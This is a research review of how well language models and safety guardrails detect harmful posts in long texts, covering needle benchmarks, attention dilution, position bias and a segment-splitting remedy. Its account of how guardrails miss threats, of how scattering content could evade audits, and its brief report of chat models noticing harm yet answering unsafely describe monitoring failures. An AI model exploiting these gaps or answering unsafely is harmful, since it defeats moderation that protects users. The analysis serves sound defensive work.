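A model has to find the threat in a 400-post thread before it can judge it. Researchers have tested the leading models far more often on finding harmless facts than harmful ones, so the tests with harmless facts are the best evidence on whether current models can do this. A low score suggests that a model will also have trouble finding harmful passages, but a high score is weaker evidence that it will notice them, because the test question tells the model what to look for.

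### Facts in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The researchers reordered the passages so that the answer appeared at different points, from the beginning of the text to the end.

Most models did best when the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56% when it received no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages. Thirty passages came to about 6,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the moderator's thread.

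These models are long out of date, and at least one later model does not show the effect. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact appears in the text, even when the text nearly fills the context window.

### Removing shared words

A model could find the needle in Kamradt's original test by matching words from the question. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes this shortcut. For example, the needle might be that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

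The benchmark tested 12 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of less than 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, ten scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two of them on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary set of questions about documents.

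| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 37% | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, document questions | 86% | 82% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 31% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B, document questions | 85% | 80% | 77% | 75% |

Qwen2.5-7B, which Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested on harmful sentences, lost more than half its NoLiMa score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens but only about a ninth of its score on the document questions. The two tests differ in other ways, so the lack of shared words in NoLiMa may not explain the whole difference. Both models also missed most of the NoLiMa needles at 4,000 tokens, which suggests that the association itself is difficult for them and that length makes it harder.

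Finding harmful content is more like NoLiMa than the older tests, so a model's score on a test that allows word matching probably overstates how well it would find a post such as "I know where you park".

A model can give a wrong answer in NoLiMa because it failed to find the needle or because it found the needle but failed to make the connection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark to tell these apart by requiring the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. A model that cites the right sentence but gives the wrong answer has found the needle. The texts are up to a million characters long, or about 250,000 tokens.

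### Scores at up to a million tokens

Developers now commonly report a test called MRCR for very long inputs. The model receives a long conversation in which the user has made the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs. It has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem. The score measures how closely its output matches the right text. The table shows results for the version with eight such replies.

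| Model | Shorter inputs (tokens) | Longest inputs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% (256,000 to 512,000) | 74% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% (256,000) | 78% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% (256,000) | 32% (1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% (128,000, average) | 54% (1 million) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% (128,000, average) | 26% (1 million) |

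All of these scores come from the models' developers. OpenAI published the first two rows, allthings.how took the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card, and the last two rows are from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. R&D World warns that the test has changed over time, which makes older and newer scores hard to compare. The table is therefore a better guide to how length affects each model's scores than to which model is best.

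OpenAI's models improved quickly. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 37% on the longest inputs in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96% in September. Anthropic's progress was less steady. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens and Opus 4.6 scored 76%. Opus 4.7 then lost more than half of that gain. A moderator who switches to a newer model can't assume it will be better at finding things.

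A model with a low MRCR score may have located all eight poems but reproduced the wrong one. Finding a single threat doesn't require a model to tell near-identical passages apart or keep track of their order. The moderator's thread, at about 40,000 tokens, is also far shorter than these inputs. The strongest models should therefore have little trouble finding a post in it if the moderator describes the post precisely.

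Less specific tasks may still cause problems. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Such models are nearly perfect on the standard needle test, but Chroma found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database, an alternative to long inputs, so it has an interest in this result.

### Scattered facts

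In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four of the cheaper models that businesses use for large volumes of text. They built the long texts from *La Comédie humaine*, Balzac's series of novels, which they summarised to reach each target length. They then inserted invented facts about the characters, so that the models could not answer from memory.

Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for a fact stated in the text (extraction), some for a conclusion that followed from the facts (inference), and some about things the text did not mention. In the main test, the researchers put all the facts in one paragraph and placed it at ten depths in texts of ten lengths. In a second test, at each model's full context length, they scattered ten facts through the text in nine patterns.

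| Model and longest input | Extraction, all lengths | Extraction, full length | Inference, full length | Extraction, full length, scattered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1 million tokens) | 98% | 99% | 98% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini (272,000) | 96% | 89% | 88% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175,000) | 79% | 68% | 48% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (128,000) | 99% | 99% | 92% | 98% |

The last column is the average of the nine patterns. Gemini lost 18 points on this average, about as many as GPT-5 mini, although Ebrahimzadeh and Salili describe Gemini as robust to scattering. Only DeepSeek extracted scattered facts as well as it did facts in a single paragraph, but its average for inference fell from 92% to 79%.

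The researchers call the sharpest falls "distributional collapse" and attribute them to the effort of keeping track of dispersed facts. The results for GPT-5 mini don't fit this explanation well. It extracted all ten facts when they were spread evenly, the most dispersed pattern, but six when they followed a bell curve around the middle of the text and none in another pattern that also clustered them there. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted none in the bell curve pattern and five in the other central pattern.

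Much of this could be due to chance, because each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, and the model answered all the questions, ten of each kind, in a single reply. In the quiz where GPT-5 mini extracted nothing, it also got every inference question wrong and every question about missing information right. It would get exactly these scores by answering that the information was missing every time. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate that the difference between ten correct answers and none is very unlikely to be chance, but they assume the ten answers are independent. Repeating the quiz with new placements would show whether the failure recurs.

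If scattering information through a text does make models more likely to miss it, that would matter for harmful content too. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that someone could hide important information from an automated audit by scattering it through a contract or financial filing. A moderator's model might similarly miss a harassment campaign spread over 30 posts.

### Facts that models report as missing

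Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every quiz again, this time also telling the models to answer "not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and not to make anything up. At full length, GPT-5 mini's extraction score fell from 89% to 72%, while its score on questions about missing information rose from 73% to 90%. The other three models' extraction scores fell by only one or two points.

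GPT-5 mini had answered many of these questions correctly in the same text without the added instruction, so the length of the text alone can't be why it reported the facts as missing once the instruction was added. The instruction may have kept it from giving uncertain answers, much as seems to have happened with Claude 2.1 and the sandwich in Dolores Park.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser told their models to output nothing if unsure. If that instruction worked as it did on GPT-5 mini, the models had found some of the harmful sentences counted as missed but were not confident enough to list them. The instruction was the same at every length, but it could have had a larger effect in longer lists if the models became less sure of their judgements.

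### Where the weak spot is

In recent tests, some models still did worse when the facts were in the middle of the text. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5 mini's extraction score dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5's inference score fell to nearly 50% in the middle but recovered towards the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth.

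Other tests found the weak spot elsewhere. In *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models were biased towards the most recent text and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. Small models missed most harmful sentences at the end of a list, while guardrails missed most unsafe prompts in the middle of a long text.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better the closer the answer was to the end, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions had the U-shaped curve. The tests also differ in length and in where the question goes. Both Liu and colleagues and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put it after the text, so facts at the end were also the closest to the question. To find where a particular model is weak, a moderator would have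 to place a known threat at different points in a real thread and use the forum's own prompt.

### Searching and noticing

Models can find a fact much more accurately when the request comes before the text as well as after it. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the code paired with a given one. The request normally came after the list, so the models had to process all the pairs before reaching it. When the requested pair was in the worst position in the list, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 46% of the time. With the request both before and after the list, the model made no mistakes.

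Putting the question before the text hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions, where the model had to understand the passages rather than just match a code. Recognising harm also requires understanding, so putting a request to look for threats before the thread might not help much either.

A patient who gives a model a medicine leaflet and asks only when to take the tablets hasn't told it to look for a lethal dose. The model may therefore be more likely to miss the dose than its retrieval scores suggest. But developers also train models to react to harmful content, and this training may work like a permanent instruction to look for it. Models have no such training for the harmless facts used in retrieval tests, such as facts about sandwiches or random codes, so these tests can't show which effect is stronger.

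A model that scores well at finding harmless sentences in a long text may not do as well with harmful ones, even when the question points to them. In a test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence about a sandwich but often reported that the one about robbing a bank was missing.

How well a passage fits its surroundings may also affect whether a model finds it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the standard test is too easy because the needle is unrelated to the text around it. By this reasoning, a threat would be easier to find among posts about parking permits than in a heated quarrel. However, guardrails were slightly better at detecting unsafe passages when the surrounding text was similar in meaning.

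In March 2024, Alex Albert, who worked at Anthropic, reported that Claude 3 Opus had answered a needle question about pizza toppings and then remarked that the sentence containing the answer looked out of place and might be a joke or a test. The remark was unprompted, but the question had led the model to the sentence. The story is well known, but it describes only one reply and comes from an employee of the company that made the model.

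To compare searching with noticing, a tester could hide the same threat in the same thread and change only the request. In separate prompts, the tester could ask for the threat against a named member, for any posts that break the rules, and for a summary of the dispute. If the summary left out the threat, the tester could ask whether the thread contained one. A "no" would suggest that the model had not found it, but a "yes" would be harder to interpret because the second question gives the model another chance to search.

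## Explanations from attention and retrieval

When a thread grows from 100 posts to 400, the amount of attention a threat loses depends on how much more heavily the model weights it than the surrounding posts.

### The arithmetic of dilution

An attention head, one of the many parallel units that decide which earlier tokens to read from, gives each of those tokens a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose that a needle has *k* tokens, that the haystack has *n*, and that every needle token scores *d* higher than every haystack token. The needle's attention mass, the fraction of the head's attention that it receives, is then

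*k* × *e*^*d* ÷ (*k* × *e*^*d* + *n*)

If *d* is 3, each needle token gets about 20 times the attention weight of a haystack token. The table gives the attention mass of a 50-token needle for this value of *d* and two larger ones.

| Haystack tokens | *d* = 3 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 79% | 99% |
| 32,000 | 3% | 19% | 84% |

With *d* at 3, the needle's mass falls from 83% to 3% as the haystack grows from 200 to 32,000 tokens. To restore the mass to 83%, *e*^*d* has to grow by the same factor as the haystack, 160, so *d* has to rise by ln 160, or about 5.1. Each time the haystack doubles again, *d* has to rise by another 0.7.

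In a real thread, the harmless posts would have different scores. A furious but harmless post might score almost as high as the threat and would draw far more attention away from it than a post about parking permits would.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a softmax attention head can't stay focused on a few tokens as the input grows indefinitely. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token can receive more than *e*^δ ÷ *n* of the head's attention, where *n* is now the total number of tokens. Because a model builds its inputs from a fixed vocabulary, δ has an upper limit, so the weight on every token approaches zero as the input grows. The researchers also trained a small model to pick the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention went almost entirely to the right item at that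 size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

The proof doesn't establish how long a text has to be before this matters. On a file of computer code about 4,000 tokens long, the average δ across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B was 5.7, with individual heads ranging from 2.3 to 14.8. If those values also hold for longer text, a 50-token needle among 32,000 other tokens could receive at most 32% of the attention in a head with the average spread, but more than 99.9% in the head with the widest spread. Any resistance to dilution at this length would therefore have to come from a minority of heads.

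### From attention to output

Paying little attention to relevant tokens does not necessarily change a model's answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard what it reads from irrelevant tokens, so the signal from the relevant ones can survive even if they received little attention. Evidence for attention dilution therefore has to include its effect on what the model computes.

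Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this effect in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. They increased the collection from 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). The table shows two measurements from one layer, where the model selects its answer: the size of the relevant document's contribution relative to the whole attention output, and how often at least one head ranked that document first. It also shows how often the model named the document.

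| Documents | Relative size of contribution | Ranked first by a head | Named by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 96% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36%, so the signal it passed on was still fairly strong, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents. Individual heads found the right document more often than the model named it, which suggests that other heads outweighed some correct findings. The paper is inconsistent about how often the heads found it, since a separate table gives a rate of nearly 100% at every size.

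Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a version in which the scores grow with the logarithm of the number of documents, much as the formula requires. With 10,000 documents, it identified the right one about 17% of the time, up from 0.2% in the original. This is good evidence that dilution caused much of the original failure. But the relevant document's attention mass in that layer rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%, so a model can sometimes succeed even when nearly all its attention goes elsewhere.

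The smallest collection was slightly longer than the moderator's thread, and dilution did little damage there. But the model had been trained specifically for this task and was given a question describing the document it needed. A model looking for any breach of the forum's rules has a vaguer target, which probably makes *d* smaller.

### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads mainly retrieve relevant passages from far back in the input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* by running about 600 needle tests on each of several open models. As a model wrote its answer, they checked which input token each head attended to most. If that token was in the needle and matched the token the model was writing, they counted it as copied by that head. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied,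 so a head that copied 9 of 10 tokens would score 0.9.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the researchers' threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Models trained further for chat or for longer inputs used largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

Wu and colleagues then disabled heads to see whether the models needed them. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50%, while disabling random heads had much less effect. In the test with the sandwich in Dolores Park, a model without its retrieval heads recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. With only some disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out the park.

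When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. Such tokens act as attention sinks, which absorb a head's surplus attention weight. *FocuSFT* (2026) treats sinks as functional, since a head must distribute all of its weight across tokens, but notes that they leave less attention for meaningful content.

Retrieval heads explain how a model repeats a fact when asked for it. They may not explain how it recognises a threat, because a guardrail's verdict is a word such as "unsafe" that need not appear in the post. The verdict may therefore depend on different heads, which Wu and colleagues' method could not identify because it only counts copied words.

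### Causes of position bias

The dilution formula gives the same result wherever the needle is, so it can't explain why models miss more needles in some positions than in others unless *d* depends on position. One proposed cause is causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Every later post in a thread can draw on the first post, both directly and through the posts in between, so the first post's influence builds up from layer to layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that this favours the beginning of a text. It also describes an opposing effect from position encoding, the information a model receives about where tokens are. Common forms of this encoding weaken attention over long distances, which favours recent text.

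Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that models favour the beginning and end of a text even before training and without any position encoding. In this account, causal masking favours the beginning, and residual connections favour the end by carrying each token's own information directly from one layer to the next. Text in the middle has neither advantage. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine all three mechanisms and also find that influence is often lowest in the middle.

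These theories concern how much influence a position has, regardless of what the text there says. They fit the results for guardrails checking prompts, which did worst when the harmful content was in the middle, but not the results for guardrails checking responses or for small chat models reading lists. The architecture alone would not produce different patterns for prompts and responses, so training or the input format must matter too.

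The advantage of placing the needle at the end was also unstable. Chen and colleagues found that average recall for prompts with the needle at the very end fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. Some guardrails began to give unreadable answers at the longer length, which may account for part of the drop.

Training can probably overcome much of the architectural bias. Chowdhury does not claim otherwise, and some later models extract facts almost equally well from any position in the text.

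### Inside six guardrails

The most direct evidence on harmful text comes from six of the guardrails in SafetyNIAH, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues gave them unsafe inputs and measured attention from the last token, where the guardrail produces its verdict. They averaged the attention over all heads and layers and split it among the needle, the haystack and everything else, such as the guardrail's instructions.

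The needle's attention mass fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between inputs of 256 and 32,768 words. If the guardrails had spread their attention evenly, it would have fallen by a factor of about 128, in line with the growth of the text. Relative to its share of the text, the needle received 25 to 43 times as much attention in the longest inputs as in the shortest. The guardrails' attention was therefore selective, but this doesn't mean that they adapted to the longer text, because in the worked example the needle's mass falls by a factor of only 27 while the haystack grows 160 times, with no change in *d*.

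Chen and colleagues next measured the logit margin, the guardrail's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". The guardrail labels an input unsafe when the margin is positive. As the text grew, the average margin on unsafe inputs shrank in all six guardrails, and in several of them the margins for many inputs became negative. When copies of the needle filled the text, most margins stayed stable or rose slightly.

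The researchers checked whether attention, margin and recall were correlated across 48 combinations of six guardrails and eight text lengths. All three fall as texts get longer, so they would be correlated even if they had nothing else in common. A partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that length can account for.

| Quantities compared | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
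| Needle attention and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Needle attention and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The highest of these correlations is the least informative, because the margin largely determines the verdict. The correlation of 0.56 between attention and recall is more useful. Squaring it gives 0.31, so attention accounts for about a third of the variation in recall not explained by length. But this correlation could reflect differences between models, since a better guardrail might attend more to the needle and also classify it more accurately for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues say that the correlations are consistent with a causal chain but don't prove one.

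The account also doesn't fully explain the results for repeated needles. Chen and colleagues say that without dilution, neither the margin nor recall falls, but across 13 guardrails, recall on repeated needles fell by 18 points. Either the six guardrails they examined internally are less sensitive to length than the others, or length lowers recall in a way that the margins don't capture.

### A few heads do much of the reading

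Attention to the needle was concentrated in a few heads. The 5% of heads that attended to it most accounted for between 28% and 52% of all needle attention, depending on the guardrail, and the top 10% accounted for between 44% and 71%. No single head accounted for more than 3%, so a guardrail does not depend on one head to detect the needle.

Chen and colleagues also ranked heads by selectivity, which is the attention per needle token divided by the attention per haystack token. They selected the top 5% across all lengths, most of which were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. These heads gave more attention per token to the needle than to the haystack at every length.

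The same heads were mostly selective in the base models too, before any safety training. At the longest length, the guardrails' leading heads gave the needle 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base models' own leading heads did. Safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that base models already have retrieval heads.

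The heads may respond to the needle because it is out of place rather than because it is harmful. The researchers took all of these measurements on unsafe needles in Wikipedia text, where even a harmless chat message or request would stand out. Running the analysis on safe needles would distinguish between these explanations.

The results suggest that guardrails often fail to flag a harmful passage even though they process it differently from the surrounding text. In the longest inputs, this difference is still present inside the guardrail, but it has too little effect on the final score.

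### Testing the cause directly

Correlations can't show what would happen if a guardrail processed the text differently, so Chen and colleagues intervened in two ways, using unsafe inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words.

One test varied which parts of the text the guardrail could attend to. Unsafe recall was 48% with the full text, 70% with only the needle and the guardrail's instructions, and 24% with the same amount of random haystack instead. Shortening the input therefore doesn't help unless the harmful part remains visible.

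The 24% is surprisingly high, since the needle was hidden and the haystack had passed a strict safety filter. The guardrails may have picked up traces of the needle through other tokens, or hiding most of the text may have caused false alarms. In either case, some correct verdicts on full texts may not come from reading the needle directly.

This test shows that the surrounding text causes many of the misses, but not that it does so by drawing attention away from the harmful passage. Hiding the surrounding text also removes thousands of words that count as evidence that the text is safe. A guardrail that read every passage perfectly but judged the text as a whole would therefore also catch more harmful content when the surrounding text was hidden.

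The second test was more specific to attention. The researchers multiplied the final token's attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8 in the selected 5% of heads, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered recall, so the selected heads contribute to the verdict.

However, even the largest gain is less than a third of the 22 points that came from hiding the haystack. Weak amplification is probably not the reason. Chen and colleagues report that the leading heads gave the needle an average of 3% to 15% of their attention in the longest inputs. Multiplying a mass *m* by 8 and rescaling gives

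8*m* ÷ (1 + 7*m*)

which turns 3% into about 20% and 15% into nearly 60%. The needle would then have had a substantial share on these heads, and yet most of the lost recall did not return.

Attention remained diluted in the other 95% of heads, which together may matter more than the selected ones. The amplification also applied only to the final token. Needle tokens that follow haystack text have already attended to that text in earlier layers, which could alter how the model represents the threat before the final token attends to it. The gains had not levelled off at a factor of 8, so stronger amplification might have recovered more. Amplifying attention in all heads, and separately for all later tokens, would help show where the rest of the loss arises.

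Chen, Gollapudi, Veličković, Wu and their colleagues all took their internal measurements from open models, not from leading commercial chat models. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on their document task, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 16% as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. That fall is consistent with dilution, but the test measured only the model's answers, so it can't rule out other causes.

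### Safety training on short texts

Guardrails might fail on long texts because their safety training used short ones. Chen and colleagues consider this a cause but did not test it by training a guardrail on longer texts. The strongest evidence is that kNNGuard became much better at ranking long prompts once its stored examples were also long, though kNNGuard isn't a trained classifier. AprielGuard's high recall after training on long texts is also consistent with this explanation, but nobody trained a version on short texts alone for comparison.

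At 32,768 words, the guardrails' attention heads still gave the needle considerably more attention than the base models' heads did, which complicates this explanation. If safety training had taught the guardrails something that works only in short inputs, that advantage should have disappeared in long ones. The attention patterns they learned therefore carried over, at least in part. The guardrails may not have learned how to classify an input when the relevant passage is a tiny part of it.

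Training on short texts also can't be the whole explanation, because guardrails caught about two thirds of the unsafe inputs among the longest texts made of repeated needles, which were just as unfamiliar in length. A direct test would train two copies of one guardrail on the same harmful passages, adding harmless text to the passages for only one copy.

### Expectations about how common harm is

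Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model may miss rare harm because of an expectation that texts contain a certain amount of it. A fixed expectation does not easily explain their finding that the share of sentences flagged rose and fell with the share that were actually harmful.

An expectation that the model forms from the text itself would fit better. After hundreds of harmless sentences, a model could reasonably require stronger evidence before classifying the next one as harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sentence is harmful equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sentence. If the share of harmful sentences drops from 50% to 1%, the prior odds drop from 1:1 to 1:99, and the evidence has to be 99 times as strong to reach the same conclusion.

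The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, close to the 5.1 by which *d* has to rise in the dilution example. Both explanations therefore predict a similar pattern, in which recall falls steadily as harm becomes rarer and the model misses veiled threats before open ones. Recall figures alone are not enough to distinguish the explanations. Stating in the prompt how many sentences are harmful might help, because it would change the expectation without removing any of the harmless text.

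The explanation fits guardrails less well. A guardrail has to decide whether a text contains any unsafe passage, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. A reasonable expectation would therefore lead it to flag long texts more often, but most guardrails flagged them less often. A guardrail could have learned that long inputs are usually safe. That would explain some of the fall in recall on repeated needles, but not why recall fell so much further when harmless text replaced most of the copies.

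### Competition from the assigned task

A chat model usually has a task besides judging harm, such as summarising a document, and its training to complete that task may outweigh its training to object. Chat models in LongSafetyBench often showed that they had noticed harm and still chose an unsafe answer, as this explanation predicts. A simple failure to find the harmful passage would not explain that result.

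This explanation would also fit GPT-4o's behaviour in LongSafety, where related text lowered its safety more than random words did, and a short document was enough to produce most of the effect. But dilution could explain part of the difference between related text and random words, since tokens on the same topic may get attention scores closer to the request's and so take more attention away from it.

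A task could affect detection through retrieval heads. In Wu and colleagues' tests, these heads picked out the words needed to answer a question, so if a patient asked when to take the tablets, the heads might pick out the schedule but not a lethal dose elsewhere in the text. Wu and colleagues did not test this with harmful passages.

Competition from another task can't explain the misses in SafetyNIAH or in the sentence lists, where finding harm was the whole task. It also doesn't predict that longer texts should worsen results for the same task. When researchers gave models harmful texts to translate or otherwise process, longer texts barely changed how often most models responded harmfully. The explanation therefore applies mainly to what chat models do with harmful content they have found, or to harmful content they weren't asked to find.

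### Damage from length alone

A long input can make a model less accurate even when the model can find everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed the information for a problem at the start of an input and the question at the end, with essays in between. They also asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24% lower than on short inputs.

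Du and colleagues tested recitation and problem solving separately, so a model's ability to recite a passage on request doesn't prove that it used the passage properly while solving the problem. A further experiment largely avoids this difficulty by blocking all attention to the filler. The model could read only the information and the question, which stayed as far apart as before, so dilution could not occur. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 hidden tokens.

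| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler / hidden filler | Mistral-7B, no filler / hidden filler |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97% / 47% | 66% / 32% |
| School mathematics | 86% / 67% | 65% / 49% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% / 42% | 54% / 42% |
| Writing code | 57% / 7% | 35% / 27% |

Distance between the information and the question isn't the only factor in these losses. In another version, Du and colleagues put both together at the end of the input, after 30,000 blank spaces, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They suspect that models become less reliable at positions rarely seen in training, which would make the drop partly another effect of training on short texts.

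The same effect in guardrails could explain the 18-point fall on repeated needles. It could also explain why recall was 70% when guardrails saw only the needle in a long input, since the same six guardrails averaged 79% on 256-word inputs. This second comparison is uncertain because the two figures come from different tests. The baseline in the attention test was 48%, while the main benchmark implies about 40% at most for these guardrails at those lengths.

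Length alone still can't explain most of the loss in SafetyNIAH, where recall fell far more for diluted needles than for repeated ones at the same length. Length may also have a smaller effect on stronger models. With 30,000 blank spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost no more than 7 points on any of the four tasks, and it added the numbers perfectly. None of the tasks involved harmful text, and recognising an open threat takes less reasoning than most of them. Recognising a threat that depends on several earlier posts would be closer to these tasks, because a model could find all of those posts and still fail to put them together.

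## Changes that restore detection

If a guardrail misses a threat because harmless posts surround it, removing those posts or weakening their influence should restore detection. Telling a chat model to put safety first should help more if the model finds the threat but prioritizes its assigned task. Researchers have tried both kinds of change, and the results help test the explanations as well as the remedies.

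### Splitting the text

The simplest remedy is to cut a long text into short segments, have the guardrail classify each one, and flag the whole text if the guardrail flags any segment. Chen and colleagues tried this on six guardrails with segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The moderator's thread of 30,000 words would yield 59 segments at the largest size and 469 at the smallest. A threat of about 22 words would make up 4% of a 512-word segment and a third of a 64-word one.

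The best segment size varied with text length, so the researchers built a lookup table for each guardrail. For each of eight text lengths, and separately for prompts and responses, they chose the setting with the highest F1 score for unsafe texts, which combines recall and precision. The options included not splitting the text. They chose the settings using 70% of the needles and tested them on the rest. In use, the guardrail first classifies the whole text, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting for that length and checks the segments.

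Splitting the texts, with settings taken from a lookup table according to text length, raised the average F1 score on SafetyNIAH from 65% to 82%. The score fell from 85% on the shortest texts to 79% on the longest, compared with a fall from 83% to 40% without splitting. Using one fixed setting for all lengths still gave 80%, so most of the gain came from splitting rather than from the lookup table.

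The guardrails could therefore recognise most of the passages they had missed. But splitting the text can't show why they missed them, because it changes several things at once. Each input is shorter and more like the short texts used in training, and harmful content makes up a larger share of it. Splitting also changes the test from whether the text as a whole is unsafe to whether any part of it is.

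### False alarms and computing cost

As with the filters that rejected long lists of harmless summaries, false alarms add up. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 segments is

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

The table shows the average share of safe texts that the six guardrails wrongly flagged when Chen and colleagues used the same segment size throughout.

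| Length of text | 64-word segments | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 4,096 words | 44% | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,768 words | 75% | 58% | 45% | 35% |

With 512-word segments, false alarms rose from 14% for a single segment to 35% for 64 segments, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.4% for each added segment. Ordinary text, such as a forum's angry but harmless posts, would probably produce more false alarms, because the Wikipedia filler had already passed a strict safety filter.

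The lookup table avoids the worst combinations. With it, the guardrails wrongly flagged 29% of safe texts across all lengths, up from 17% without splitting. The average F1 and precision imply that the share of unsafe texts they caught also rose, from roughly 54% to 84%, so they became better at telling safe and unsafe texts apart.

The F1 scores overstate how useful the improvement would be on most forums. About 58% of the texts in SafetyNIAH are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 73%, which is higher than the guardrails' average without splitting. If only 10 of a forum's 1,000 threads contained a threat, then at the rates above, splitting would increase the number of threats caught from about five to eight, but also the number of harmless threads flagged from about 170 to 290. The moderator would at least know which segment caused each flag and could check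 a few hundred words rather than the whole thread.

Chen and colleagues measured computation by the number of tokens processed, relative to processing the text once. With the lookup table, splitting required 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. The guardrail processes many texts twice and has to process its instructions again with each segment. The token count probably overstates the extra computation for long texts, since attention takes less computation per token in short segments.

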